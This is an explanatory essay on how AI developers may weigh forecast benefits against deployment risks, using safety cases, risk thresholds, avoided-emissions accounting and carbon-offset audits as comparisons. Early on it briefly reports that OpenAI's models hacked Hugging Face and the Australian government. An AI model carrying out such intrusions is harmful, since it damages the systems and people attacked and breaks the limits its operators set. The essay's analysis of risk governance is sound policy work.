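# How AI developers may count future benefits when justifying risky deployment

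## What it means to count a benefit against a risk

Companies that develop advanced AI systems largely decide for themselves when to release them. People use these systems for fraud and hacking, and researchers worry about more serious harms, such as help with making biological weapons. Developers often respond with a *benefit claim*, a statement that deploying the system will produce some good, which they offer as a reason to accept its risks. The good is usually in the future, such as a cure, lower emissions or better defence against hackers. People in other fields make similar claims. Manufacturers take credit for emissions that their products prevent, drug companies ask regulators to accept side effects because a drug helps patients recover, and virologists defend dangerous experiments on the grounds that they might help stop pandemics.

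In the autumn of 2026 an interviewer on Politico's podcast *Decoded* asked Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, how his view of new AI rules differed from that of Anthropic, a rival developer, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. "We believe that the world should accept some bad things happening," Altman replied, for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's agency. He would not give those up for a world without major hacks or scams, because he expected people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the Australian government during the preceding summer. Altman also said that people should accept bounded risks that they understand but refuse "really catastrophic risk".

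The hacks had already happened, but much of the benefit was still only predicted. How much should a predicted benefit count against a risk that people face today, and who should judge it?

### Safety cases and risk-benefit cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Engineers list the events that could cause harm, estimate how likely and severe each one is, reduce the risks they can, and compare the remaining risk with a limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing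 should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

The safety standard is the same whatever the purpose of the flight. An engine that fails too often stays on the ground whether the aircraft carries holidaymakers or a transplant surgeon, and an airline could not strengthen its safety case by describing the good that surgeons do.

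A *risk-benefit case* is an argument that the benefits of a deployment justify its risks. The greater the benefits, the more harm it can justify, with no fixed limit. Doctors give chemotherapy, which is poisonous, because untreated cancer is usually worse. Suppose an AI system's expected harm is 100 deaths. It would fail a safety limit of ten deaths even if its developer promised a cure for a disease. But in a risk-benefit case that simply compares lives lost with lives saved, the developer could turn a refusal into an approval by raising its forecast of lives saved from 90 to 110.

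Altman's answer contains both kinds of argument, since it sets a ceiling on catastrophic risk and allows trade-offs beneath it. Many industries already use two limits. Regulators reject any risk above the upper limit. Between the two limits, they require firms to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which means adding safeguards until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a study of how such limits might work for the most capable general-purpose systems, describes their use in nuclear power, aerospace and shipping. ALARP weighs the cost of a safeguard against the safety it adds, so the product's benefits don't count directly. They can still count indirectly, because the cost of a safeguard includes time, and a developer may measure the cost of each month of delay by the benefits it postpones.

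Benefits can also influence the risk threshold itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* explains that regulators can set a looser threshold when the benefit is greater. American nuclear regulators considered the risks of coal, the competing source of electricity, when they set theirs. Maritime regulators borrowed aviation's ratio of social benefit to deaths, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it may miss a fundamental scientific advance altogether. According to the same paper, a company might also learn that one of its thresholds permits too much risk and keep it anyway, because the capabilities in question bring substantial benefits. A benefit claim used in this way affects the threshold before the safety case is finished, so a reader of the safety case may never see it.

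Established risk management has a form of offset. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept one risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. The principle counts only reductions already made, so a forecast cure would not qualify.

### The basic formula

Anyone who wants to weigh a benefit against a risk has to measure both as differences:

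Benefit = expected good with the deployment − expected good without it

Risk = expected harm with the deployment − expected harm without it

"Expected" means that each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability. If a system has a 10% chance of producing a treatment that saves 50,000 lives, the expected good with the system is 5,000 lives. If other research would have had an 8% chance of finding the same treatment, the expected good without the system is 4,000 lives. The expected benefit of deploying it is therefore 1,000 lives, one-fiftieth of the 50,000 that the treatment would save.

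Lawyers use a similar comparison to establish causation, asking whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's act. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* applies this "but-for test" to harm from AI models, and the test works equally well for their benefits.

Both lines of the formula need to use the same "without" case. If a rival will soon release a similar model, as a developer may argue, holding its own back may prevent little harm, but the rival's model would also do much of the good. A developer that measures its benefits against a world with no AI and its risks against a world full of rival AI can make almost any release look worthwhile. Altman's comparison had a similar problem, because he compared broad access with severe restriction, the alternative that makes broad access look best. The extra good from immediate broad access would probably look smaller compared with a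 closer alternative, such as releasing to vetted users first, or six months later after more testing.

### The terms in one example

To see how the other terms fit together, suppose a company asks a town council for permission to rent out electric scooters. The scooters will injure some people. In return, the company promises that 10,000 rides a month will mean 10,000 fewer car trips.

The *baseline* is what would have happened without the deployment, and benefits and risks are both measured as differences from it. According to a survey, people used to walk or take the bus for 6,000 of these journeys, which leaves 4,000 former car trips. But old habits are only a first guess at the baseline. The town is about to close a car park, which would have ended 1,000 of those car trips anyway. A benefit has *additionality* if it would not have occurred without the action credited for it, so only 3,000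 of the avoided car trips are additional.

The riders also needed the town's new cycle lane, and would have kept driving without it. *Attribution* is the division of credit for one outcome among the parties that contributed to it, here the company and the town. If both claim all 3,000 avoided trips, their annual reports add up to 6,000, twice the actual reduction. This is *double counting*. Other residents then make 500 extra drives because the road is emptier. This is *rebound*, extra consumption caused by a saving, which cancels some or all of that saving. Traffic has therefore fallen by 2,500 trips a month, a quarter of what was promised. Companies can make the same errors when they estimate the emissions their products avoid.

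The council can count the benefit when the company forecasts it (*advance credit*) or wait until somebody has measured it (*credit on results*). The choice matters because the injuries start in the first week, long before anyone has a year of traffic counts.

Now a second company applies, with much the same scooters. They would injure twelve people a year, which is their *absolute risk*. But if the council turned the company away, most of its customers would hire the first company's scooters, and ten of the twelve injuries would happen anyway. The second company's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what others already pose, is therefore two injuries a year. The company is less likely to mention that the same reasoning applies to its benefits, since most of the car trips its scooters replaced would have been avoided anyway.

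*Netting* means reporting only the difference between benefits and harms. If lighter traffic prevents fifteen injuries and scooters injure twelve people, a netted report shows three injuries avoided. A council that sees only that figure doesn't learn that twelve people were injured, so it can't ask who they were.

### Unsettled limits

Nobody has settled how much risk from AI is acceptable or how to express that limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that a developer's published safety policy should state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international group of experts, these policies typically contain no explicit numerical limit on risk. Most rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must add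 safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that such thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect outside factors that affect how likely it is. This is a serious gap in a risk-benefit case, because a developer can forecast how many lives its model will save but can't get an expected number of deaths from a capability threshold to compare with that forecast.

Older industries offer limited guidance because their risk limits vary widely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a comparison of the limits that various industries and countries place on the yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths. The loosest limit, one in a million, is 100,000 times the strictest, one in a hundred billion.

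It is unclear whether developers should add up costs and benefits at all. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, and note that it struggles with public goods and with harms that are hard to measure. Some developers use it anyway, and Anthropic includes a cost-benefit test in its risk reports. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a deployment carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite. No finite benefit could then outweigh it, so no such deployment could be justified. They turn to ALARP to avoid this problem, but the difficulty then lies in judging what is "grossly disproportionate". It is also unclear how to combine separate risks, and Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model whose other risks are acceptable.

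Many developers use marginal risk to avoid fixing an absolute limit. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) accepts a version of this for models that a company uses only in-house, saying the safety case should argue that such use poses no meaningfully greater marginal risk than publicly available AI and other tools. This is sound as a but-for comparison, but repeating it can let risk accumulate, because each release becomes part of the next one's baseline. If ten successive releases each raise total risk by 5%, each increase can look modest, but the total ends up 63% higher. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk. The problem gets worse if a company may also count rivals' future releases. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*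 points out that each company can then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### The developer's conflict of interest

Because so much is unsettled, the judgement depends heavily on who makes it. Feakins and colleagues explain that in safety engineering, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the risk that remains after all the safeguards. For advanced AI, the risk owner is usually the developer, which gains money and market position from the release and also writes the forecast of benefits and the estimate of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

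According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once they know its size. Setting the limit beforehand removes that temptation but tempts them to produce a low estimate instead, and risk estimates are uncertain enough to make this easy. One remedy the paper proposes is to divide the estimate among separate assessors. For a biological attack, each would judge a single stage, such as acquiring the agent or releasing it, so that no one assessor controls the total.

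Benefit forecasts are prone to the same bias in the opposite direction, and the same remedy applies. One assessor could estimate the chance that a model finds a drug candidate, another the chance that the drug passes its trials, and a third how soon it would have arrived without the model. Benefit forecasts need this at least as much as risk forecasts do, because their errors are harder to notice. There is no incident to report when a predicted cure never arrives, whereas an unpredicted harm has victims and leads to an investigation.

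Outsiders can do little to correct the forecast while the developer holds the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that third-party assessors may be free of conflicts of interest but often lack the access they need to assess risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes companies as knowing what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence about hostile groups and society's weak points, so a developer's estimate of harm may be too low even when it is honest. Its forecast of benefits draws on the capability and usage records that an outsider would need in order to challenge it.

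Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. It is now weaker evidence of that, because companies are under pressure to release quickly and AI can generate text that looks coherent with no human understanding behind it. Barrett and colleagues want decision makers to show that they can explain, challenge and revise the argument for a deployment, and to list what they do not understand. They tried the method on two scenarios but have not yet used the resulting tests with a real decision maker. They also write that people who control whether an AI system runs must understand its benefits as well as its risks. However, their method requires a separate justification only for safety, so a decision maker could complete it without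 defending any forecast of benefit.

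## How companies count emissions their products avoid

Manufacturers have claimed for years that their products benefit the climate, and accountants have written detailed rules for these claims. A typical claim is that a product prevents greenhouse gas emissions because its buyers would otherwise have used something dirtier. Nobody can observe what those buyers would have done, so the company has to estimate it, and the company benefits when its estimate of avoided emissions is large.

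*Many Companies Inaccurately Estimate the Climate Benefits of Their Products* (Russell and Akopian, 2019) reports that 36% of the companies that responded to a 2017 survey claimed to sell products that helped consumers avoid emissions. The World Resources Institute (WRI), an environmental research organisation, reviewed more than 300 companies' claims that their products avoided emissions. None of the companies explicitly considered how their products might increase emissions, and most gave too little information for anyone to judge the claim.

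WRI's *Estimating and Reporting the Comparative Emissions Impacts of Products* sets out a framework for both kinds of effect. Industry bodies have since written more detailed rules. The World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), an association of large companies, publishes voluntary rules that it does not present as a formal standard. The current version, WBCSD's *Guidance on Avoided Emissions* (2025), replaced one from 2023. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has a method for digital technology, L.1480. The version in force, ITU's *Enabling the Net Zero transition* (2025), replaced one from December 2022.

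### The calculation

A company first chooses a product and defines the service it provides, such as heating an average house for ten years. This lets the company compare appliances with different lifetimes. In a ten-year comparison, a boiler that lasts 15 years counts as two-thirds of a boiler.

Next, the company chooses a baseline, which is what the product replaces. It then estimates the emissions per unit for both the product and the baseline, over the whole life cycle from raw materials to disposal. The life cycle matters because a product can cause more emissions than the baseline at one stage but fewer overall. Russell and Akopian give the example of a Japanese company whose double-glazed windows cause more emissions in the factory than single glazing does. The company estimated that over 30 years the windows avoid about 217 kilograms of carbon dioxide per square metre because rooms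 need less energy.

Finally, the company multiplies the difference by the number of units sold:

Avoided emissions = units sold × (emissions per unit in the baseline − emissions per unit with the product)

Here is an example with invented figures. A company sells 10,000 heat pumps, which warm homes using electricity. Each lasts 15 years and causes 20 tonnes of emissions, 2 from manufacture and disposal, and 18 from the electricity it uses. A new gas boiler would cause 40 tonnes over the same period. The company therefore claims that each heat pump avoids 20 tonnes, or 200,000 tonnes in total.

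Now change only the baseline:

| What buyers would otherwise have used | Baseline emissions per home (tonnes) | Avoided per home (tonnes) | Total for 10,000 sales (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their old oil boiler, for another 15 years | 60 | 40 | 400,000 |
| A new gas boiler | 40 | 20 | 200,000 |
| The market average: 70% gas boilers, 30% similar heat pumps | 34 | 14 | 140,000 |
| A rival's more efficient heat pump | 17 | −3 | −30,000 |

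The same 10,000 machines either avoid 400,000 tonnes of emissions or add 30,000, depending on what they are compared with. Comparing them with the market average gives a lower total than comparing them with a gas boiler, because 3,000 of the buyers would have bought a heat pump anyway. Only the other 7,000 sales are additional, and each avoids 20 tonnes.

WBCSD tells companies to use the most likely alternative as the baseline, so the right baseline depends on the buyer. When an appliance has worn out, such as a household's broken oil boiler, the baseline is usually the average of what people are buying that year. Where the law requires a replacement, it is the average product that complies. In a town that had banned boilers from new homes, the alternative to a heat pump would be another heat pump, and its avoided emissions could be negative.

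A company may take credit for replacing a boiler that still works, but it must justify doing so, and it can count the old boiler in the baseline only until that boiler would have worn out. If the oil boilers had three years left, a baseline of three years of oil heating followed by twelve years at the market average would give a total of 192,000 tonnes, less than half of the 400,000 in the table.

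### Why avoided emissions stay out of the inventory

Most large companies also publish an *inventory*, a yearly account of the emissions from their operations and value chain. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol), which writes widely used standards for these accounts, divides the emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers a company's own operations, scope 2 the energy it buys, and scope 3 the rest of its value chain, from its suppliers to the customers who use its products. Companies track their progress by comparing each inventory with an earlier year's.

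An estimate of avoided emissions instead measures how much an action changed emissions across the whole world. That change can be in the opposite direction to the change in the company's own inventory. GHG Protocol's *Actions and Market Instruments Phase 1 Progress Update White Paper* (2026) gives the example of a company that builds its own power plant and supplies surplus electricity to its neighbours. The company's emissions may rise while emissions fall at the power stations that used to supply the neighbours. A company's inventory can also shrink without any effort on its part if regulators make the electricity grid cleaner.

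Subtracting avoided emissions from a company's inventory can hide the emissions that its products cause. In the invented example, the heat pumps add 200,000 tonnes to the company's inventory, because scope 3 includes the electricity that customers will use. With a gas boiler as the baseline, they also avoid 200,000 tonnes, so the company could subtract this and report that its heat pumps cause no emissions. With the old oil boiler as the baseline, it could report *minus* 200,000 tonnes. In either case, making and running the heat pumps would still put 200,000 tonnes into the atmosphere.

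A product can avoid emissions even when total emissions rise. When a builder puts a heat pump in a new house, emissions rise by 20 tonnes, because there was no house before. A gas boiler would have added 40 tonnes, so the heat pump avoids 20. WBCSD calls this a "lesser increase" and recommends that companies state how much of their avoided emissions total consists of real reductions. Subtracting avoided emissions from a company's own inventory would also count some reductions twice. A housing association that replaces its boilers with heat pumps will report lower emissions in its own inventory, so the manufacturer would be deducting the same saving again.

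Netting also makes an overestimate more harmful, because the company can use it to justify extra emissions. GHG Protocol's corporate standard explains this for carbon offsets, which are credits for emissions cut elsewhere. Each tonne of credit allows a company with an emissions cap to emit one more tonne. If the project behind the credit would have gone ahead anyway, global emissions are higher by the full amount credited.

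For these reasons, companies are supposed to report avoided emissions separately. GHG Protocol (2025) notes that its existing standards let companies report avoided emissions from products they have sold, but only apart from scope 1 and scope 3. WBCSD's guidance also forbids companies from subtracting avoided emissions from their reported emissions, or using them to call themselves or their products carbon neutral. Separate reporting lets a reader who distrusts the baseline ignore the avoided emissions and still know what the company emitted.

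In its 2026 white paper, GHG Protocol proposes that companies report such estimates in a "GHG impact statement" alongside their emissions inventory. A full draft standard should follow in 2027. The working group has yet to decide whether the statement will be compulsory, which baselines companies should use, and how to test additionality.

Avoided emissions could still be netted against the emissions a company causes. GHG Protocol wants companies to report the two figures separately, but it lets regulators and target-setting bodies combine them when judging whether a company has met a target. A group of electricity experts also proposed a method that would net the emissions caused by a company's power use against those avoided by its clean-energy purchases. GHG Protocol's standards board chose not to put that method to public consultation and asked for rules covering all sectors first.

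### How the estimates go wrong

The simplest way to inflate a claim of avoided emissions is to compare the product with a poor alternative. Russell and Akopian warn television makers against comparing a new model with an older one built with outdated technology. Using old data has the same effect. According to WRI, some companies with avoided-emissions targets in 2014 to 2016 used baselines from 2001 to 2005, so they could take credit for a decade of progress across their industry.

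WBCSD's guidance fixes much of this. Companies must set a new baseline for each year's sales and choose the more cautious assumption when in doubt. They must also stop claiming credit once the baseline is out of date. If a law requires every building to have insulation by 2030, an insulation company can't claim savings after that date. But WBCSD doesn't supply the baselines, and it acknowledges that nobody can prove a baseline is right, because it is hypothetical. The heat pump company might define its market as older houses, where 95% of buyers choose gas, and claim 190,000 tonnes instead of 140,000. Carbon offsets depend on the same kind of judgement, and auditors have measured how much over-crediting some of their baselines caused.

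Companies can also overstate avoided emissions by counting too many units. A tablet may use less energy than a desktop computer, but it avoids no emissions if its owner keeps using the desktop too. Russell and Akopian advise companies to count only the sales that displace another product, and not to multiply the saving per unit by the size of the market.

Companies can also report only the products that reduce emissions. Suppose half of the heat pumps go to older homes, where they avoid 70,000 tonnes. The other half go to new homes, where buyers would otherwise have chosen the more efficient rival, so these sales add 15,000 tonnes. Together the sales avoid 55,000 tonnes, but a company that reports only the sales to older homes can claim 70,000. Russell and Akopian raise this problem with the telecommunications company AT&T's target of saving ten times the carbon its operations produced. They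 argue that AT&T would have to include products that raise emissions, such as phone plans that encourage customers to replace their handsets every two years.

WBCSD's newer guidance is weaker on harmful effects than WRI's 2019 framework, which covered them as well as helpful ones. WBCSD has no method for counting "added emissions", such as those from selling a car to someone who would otherwise have kept using public transport. It does require companies to disclose what share of their revenue comes from products with avoided emissions. Readers could then see if a company had based its claim on 5% of its business, but not how much harm the other 95% did.

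WBCSD also bars claims for products used to extract or sell fossil fuels, so an engineer who connects an oil field to a cleaner electricity supply can't claim the saving. This rule removes some misleading credits, but it doesn't make companies report the emissions that such products add. In *Not greenwashing, but still…*, Le Goff (2025) found that neither Google's nor Microsoft's sustainability reports disclosed the emissions customers cause when they use AI tools for purposes such as oil exploration, although Google publicised the emissions its products had helped others avoid.

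Double counting arises in the supply chain, where a heat pump's compressor maker, assembler and installer may each claim all 140,000 tonnes. WBCSD says a company should divide the credit by its exact contribution if it can measure it, then by a proxy such as its share of the product's cost, and otherwise equally. If the compressor accounts for a fifth of the cost, its maker would get 28,000 tonnes based on cost but about 47,000 under an equal split.

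WBCSD concedes that every method of dividing the savings except the exact one involves arbitrary choices and lets companies pick the most flattering result. It therefore makes division optional and says companies that divide their savings should also publish the undivided figure. The rules are stricter within a single company, where a carmaker that also makes batteries may not add the battery's savings to those of the car that contains it. Double counting between companies remains possible, and GHG Protocol has not decided whether to prohibit it. Double counting makes industry totals unreliable, but it is less clear whether it matters for a single decision.

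Rebound is easy to leave out because it happens after the sale. Some households that switch from gas may heat more rooms if the heat pump is cheaper to run. If the 7,000 additional buyers each use a quarter more electricity than the company assumed, that adds 4.5 tonnes per home and cuts the total from 140,000 tonnes to 108,500. Rebound can also affect people who never bought the product. Braskem, a Brazilian petrochemical company, calculated that replacing tins of chocolate drink powder with plastic containers across Brazil could save 10,000 tonnes. Russell and Akopian point out that cheaper packaging might lower the drink's price and raise sales, which could cancel the saving.

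L.1480 divides the effects of digital technology into levels. Suppose a video-meeting service causes 1,000 tonnes of emissions from its own equipment and replaces flights that would have caused 5,000. At this level, it avoids a net 4,000 tonnes. An assessor also considers "higher-order" effects such as rebound. If the service helps its users win distant clients, and flights to meet those clients cause 1,500 tonnes, the net reduction falls to 2,500. CADE's *ITU adopts new standard on measuring ICT impact on climate goals* describes a companion document, L.1520, which ITU approved in March 2026 and which explicitly includes AI. L.1520 also notes that rebound is possible, but it is guidance, not a test of compliance.

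WBCSD requires companies to state whether they have identified possible rebound effects and whether their figure includes them. A company can therefore comply by describing the effects in words and leaving the figure unchanged. WBCSD says robust methods for measuring these effects do not yet exist.

Forecasts of avoided emissions are also a problem when nobody checks them later. Companies that follow WBCSD's guidance can count avoided emissions each year, which is close to taking credit for results, or claim a product's lifetime savings in the year of sale, which is advance credit. WBCSD prefers yearly counting when the forecast would be very uncertain. But it intends the lifetime method partly for companies that do not closely monitor how customers use their products, so the companies with the least evidence may claim savings earliest.

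The heat pump company's forecast depends on the electricity supply becoming cleaner. If that happens more slowly than expected, the electricity for each heat pump might cause 24 tonnes of emissions instead of 18. The total avoided would fall from 140,000 tonnes to 98,000, but the company would already have published the larger number. WBCSD recommends checking the assumptions every year and requires a recalculation at least every five years. It also encourages companies to publish the original figure beside the revised one, so readers can judge the forecast. These measures help substantially, but investors and customers may act on the first figure long before the company has to correct it.

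### The case for counting them anyway

Defenders of avoided-emissions accounting reply that, without it, useful products get no recognition. WBCSD describes a manufacturer that switches from standard windows to high-performance ones. Making the new windows emits more carbon, so the manufacturer's emissions inventory grows, but its customers use less energy. An investor who looked only at inventories might prefer a competitor that kept selling standard windows. GHG Protocol accepts that inventories leave out many worthwhile actions, and expects that clear rules for reporting those actions will encourage investment.

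WattTime's *Climate TRACE Standardized Open Data for Impact Accounting Applications v1.1* (2026) reports that dozens of standards and frameworks have adopted, or are considering, some form of accounting for the consequences of actions. WattTime supports the approach, and the number of adopters is evidence of demand for the figures but not of their accuracy.

The defenders are right that an inventory can make a company look worse even when its products reduce emissions elsewhere. That justifies publishing an estimate of the benefit, but the window manufacturer can do so without subtracting it from its own emissions. WBCSD itself acknowledges that some companies have long used avoided emissions to distract from their inventories, or even to cancel them out.

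The people who write the rules also have an interest in the results. WBCSD developed its guidance with its member companies, and ITU lists Orange, Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei, which sell digital networks or equipment, among the supporters of the 2025 revision of L.1480. Their knowledge of the products is useful, but their interest in the results makes outside checks more important. WBCSD recommends a third-party review but only requires a company to state whether it has had one. WBCSD also publishes a collection of its members' own assessments as examples of good practice, though most of these assessments have not had third-party verification.

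## What audits of carbon offsets found

Unlike most companies that claim avoided emissions, sellers of carbon offsets must have an outside firm check their figures. Each offset is a credit for one tonne of carbon dioxide. *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest offset programme, the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). By 2030 it will have generated 10.65 billion credits, roughly equal to what the United States and Europe emitted in 2019.

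*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combines 14 studies of 2,346 offset projects, covering almost a billion credits, about a fifth of the world's total. It estimates that less than 16% of those credits represent real reductions.

### How a project earns credits

A project developer first sets out the baseline. For a wind farm in the CDM, this means calculating the rate of return with and without income from credits. If the farm reaches a benchmark return only with that income, it counts as additional, because presumably nobody would have built it otherwise. A government body in the host country reviews the application, then a private verifier accredited by the CDM, and finally the CDM's Executive Board.

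Many forest-protection projects use Verra, the largest voluntary registry. Under Verra's older rules, the developer chose a "reference area" of supposedly similar forest, measured how fast trees had disappeared there, and used a model to predict how much forest the project site would lose without protection. The developer then monitored the site, a verifier checked the results, and Verra issued credits for the difference between predicted and actual losses. If a developer predicted that a forest would lose 1,000 hectares and it lost 300, the project earned credits for the carbon stored in 700 hectares of trees.

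Nobody receives credits until someone has measured the forest, but the measurement supplies only the 300. The 1,000 is a baseline forecast, which projects tended to fix for ten years, and monitoring inside the forest could not show that it was wrong. An AI developer that waited to measure its benefits before counting them would still need a baseline.

### Replacing the forecast with a comparison

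Researchers can check a forecast baseline by finding similar land that nobody enrolled in a project. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) did this for 26 sites in six countries. For each site, the researchers combined several unprotected areas into a "synthetic control", weighted so that it had lost forest at about the same rate as the site before the project began. They then compared how much forest the site and its control lost afterwards. If the control in the example above lost 400 hectares, the project saved 100 hectares instead of 700. A good control also reflects changes that a forecast misses, such as a new government policy against logging.

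Only six of the 26 sites showed evidence of less deforestation than their controls. West and colleagues could check the credits of the 18 projects that had published enough information. Those projects were expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, of which about 5.5 million, or 6%, matched real savings. Buyers had already used 14.6 million to offset their own emissions.

In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) called for the study to be retracted or heavily revised. Several of them work for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and one belonged to a Verra advisory group, but their objections are specific. The satellite data missed much of the clearing in some regions, which would make successful projects look useless. Some controls were also poor matches; three of the four used for a rainforest project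 in the Democratic Republic of Congo were mostly savanna. Small changes to the method could reverse a result. When Mitchard and colleagues removed one step in the selection of controls, a Colombian project went from losing 7,000 hectares less than its control to losing 2,500 hectares more.

They also found two calculation errors. In one, West and colleagues had compared real savings with the credits that projects expected, which was more than the projects received. Correcting both errors raised the share of credits backed by real savings from 6.1% to 9.8%. That makes little difference to the conclusion, so the dispute depends on whether bad data and bad matches hid much larger savings.

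*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations of 44 projects. Together, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the independent estimates supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). The average project's ratio was lower, at 4.1, because a few of the biggest sellers had overstated their results the most.

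The newer paper also tested the complaint about satellite data. Across 36 project sites, a European dataset showed a median forest loss of 0.26% a year, compared with 0.17% on the developers' own maps, so it was not missing deforestation that developers had found. This doesn't fully vindicate West and colleagues, who used a different dataset, and developers had not published the figures needed to repeat the test in reference areas. West is also an author of the newer paper. But evaluations that used the European data also found over-crediting, so faulty satellite data is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

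One of the six evaluations, *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), covered 52 projects in 12 countries. According to Eos' *REDD+ Results and Realities* (2025), the researchers could match only 13.2% of the credits to forest that the projects had saved.

Estimates for single projects are much less reliable than estimates for the whole market. Probst and colleagues compared two teams' results for the same 26 forest projects. One team's estimates implied that 10.5% of the credits were real, and the other's implied 18.5%, but the teams often disagreed about which projects had done well (the correlation was 0.4). A buyer could reasonably distrust either team's estimate for a particular forest and still conclude that the market had sold far too many credits.

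Swinfield and colleagues found that 36 of the 44 projects had less deforestation than their controls, although the reduction was often too small to be statistically significant. In the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*, co-author Julia Jones says that "bad credits" do not necessarily mean "bad projects". An ordinary conservation grant to these projects might have been money well spent, but harm came from using their credits to justify other emissions.

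### Results for other kinds of project

Forest protection was not the worst category. Probst and colleagues estimated the real share of credits for six types of project:

| Project type | Credits that were real | A main reason for the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power in China | 0% | Developers would have built the farms anyway |
| Forest management in the United States | 0% | Owners enrolled forests that already beat the baseline |
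| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Developers overestimated stove use and fuel savings |
| Destruction of SF6, an industrial gas | 16% | Factories produced extra gas to destroy |
| Forest protection | 25% | Developers predicted too much deforestation |
| Destruction of HFC-23, an industrial gas | 68% | Factories produced extra gas to destroy |

The two zeros mean that the underlying studies found no statistically significant reduction, so the true figures could be somewhat higher. The estimates also leave out some errors that would lower the total. For example, more than half of cookstove projects operate in areas where other projects earn credits for protecting forests, so two developers may sell credits for the same trees.

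The gas projects show that a benefit can be additional and still exaggerated. HFC-23 and SF6 are powerful greenhouse gases, and factories usually have no commercial reason to destroy them, so the credits almost certainly caused the destruction. But the credits also made the waste valuable. At two Russian SF6 projects, waste production jumped when operators could earn more credits from it, and reached up to 85 times the standard international estimate.

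One cookstove study in India was a randomised trial, so it needed no forecast or matching to create a comparison group. Researchers gave efficient stoves to 96 of 187 households, chosen at random, and found no significant difference in firewood use between the two groups. Two-fifths of the households with new stoves kept using their old stoves. The researchers suspected that some had also started to cook larger meals, a form of rebound.

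Outsiders can't see whether a wind farm needed money from carbon credits, so Calel and colleagues looked for credited farms in India that were larger, windier and closer to the grid than an uncredited farm built in the same state and year. If a developer built the worse farm without credits, the better one presumably didn't need them either. In Jangi, Gujarat, a 91.8-megawatt farm received credits, while another developer built a 7.5-megawatt farm without them at a less windy site ten miles away.

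By this test, 257 of the 476 credited farms would very likely have gone ahead anyway. They received 52% of the credits, about 27 million. This is a minimum, because the test can't detect an unnecessary subsidy to a farm with no obviously worse neighbour. To allow for possible hidden costs at the credited farms, Calel and colleagues repeated the test, counting a farm only if its neighbour was about 20% worse on every measure. The farms that still counted had received 16 million credits. In the main analysis, choosing farms by lottery would almost certainly have wasted fewer credits than the CDM did.

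### Why verification failed

Baselines can produce too many credits even when everyone is honest. Suppose forests in a region store carbon equivalent to 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare on average, and owners earn credits for anything above that. Half the forests store 80 tonnes and half store 120. The owners with 120 enrol and collect 20 credits per hectare without changing how they manage their forests. The others stay out because they would earn nothing. The baseline is accurate as a regional average, but it is too low for every forest that enrols.

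In *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, Badgley, Freeman, Hamman and colleagues (2022) compared the programme's projects with more detailed records of local forests. They estimated that the use of coarse regional averages had produced 30 million excess credits, 29.4% of those they analysed (90% confidence interval 20.1% to 37.8%). A later study of 90 projects under the same rules, which Probst and colleagues include in their review, found that owners had been cutting fewer trees than average for decades before they enrolled.

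Forecasting errors cause the same selection. Developers who predict too much deforestation expect more credits than those who predict too little, so they have more reason to enrol. Even if the errors average out across all forests, predictions for the forests that sell credits will therefore be too high on average.

Developers also had considerable freedom to choose their baselines. The projects that Swinfield and colleagues studied used four Verra methods, one of which had no defined requirement for the reference area to resemble the project. On average, reference areas were easier to reach and less densely forested than the project sites, which put them at greater risk of deforestation. For most projects, the method the developer used gave a substantial overestimate, although the rules allowed more credible alternatives.

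A competent verifier will approve a project with an inflated baseline if the rules permit that baseline. The registry Verra explains in *Beyond the Headlines* (2025) that verifiers determine whether a project has credibly followed the rules and do not invent them.

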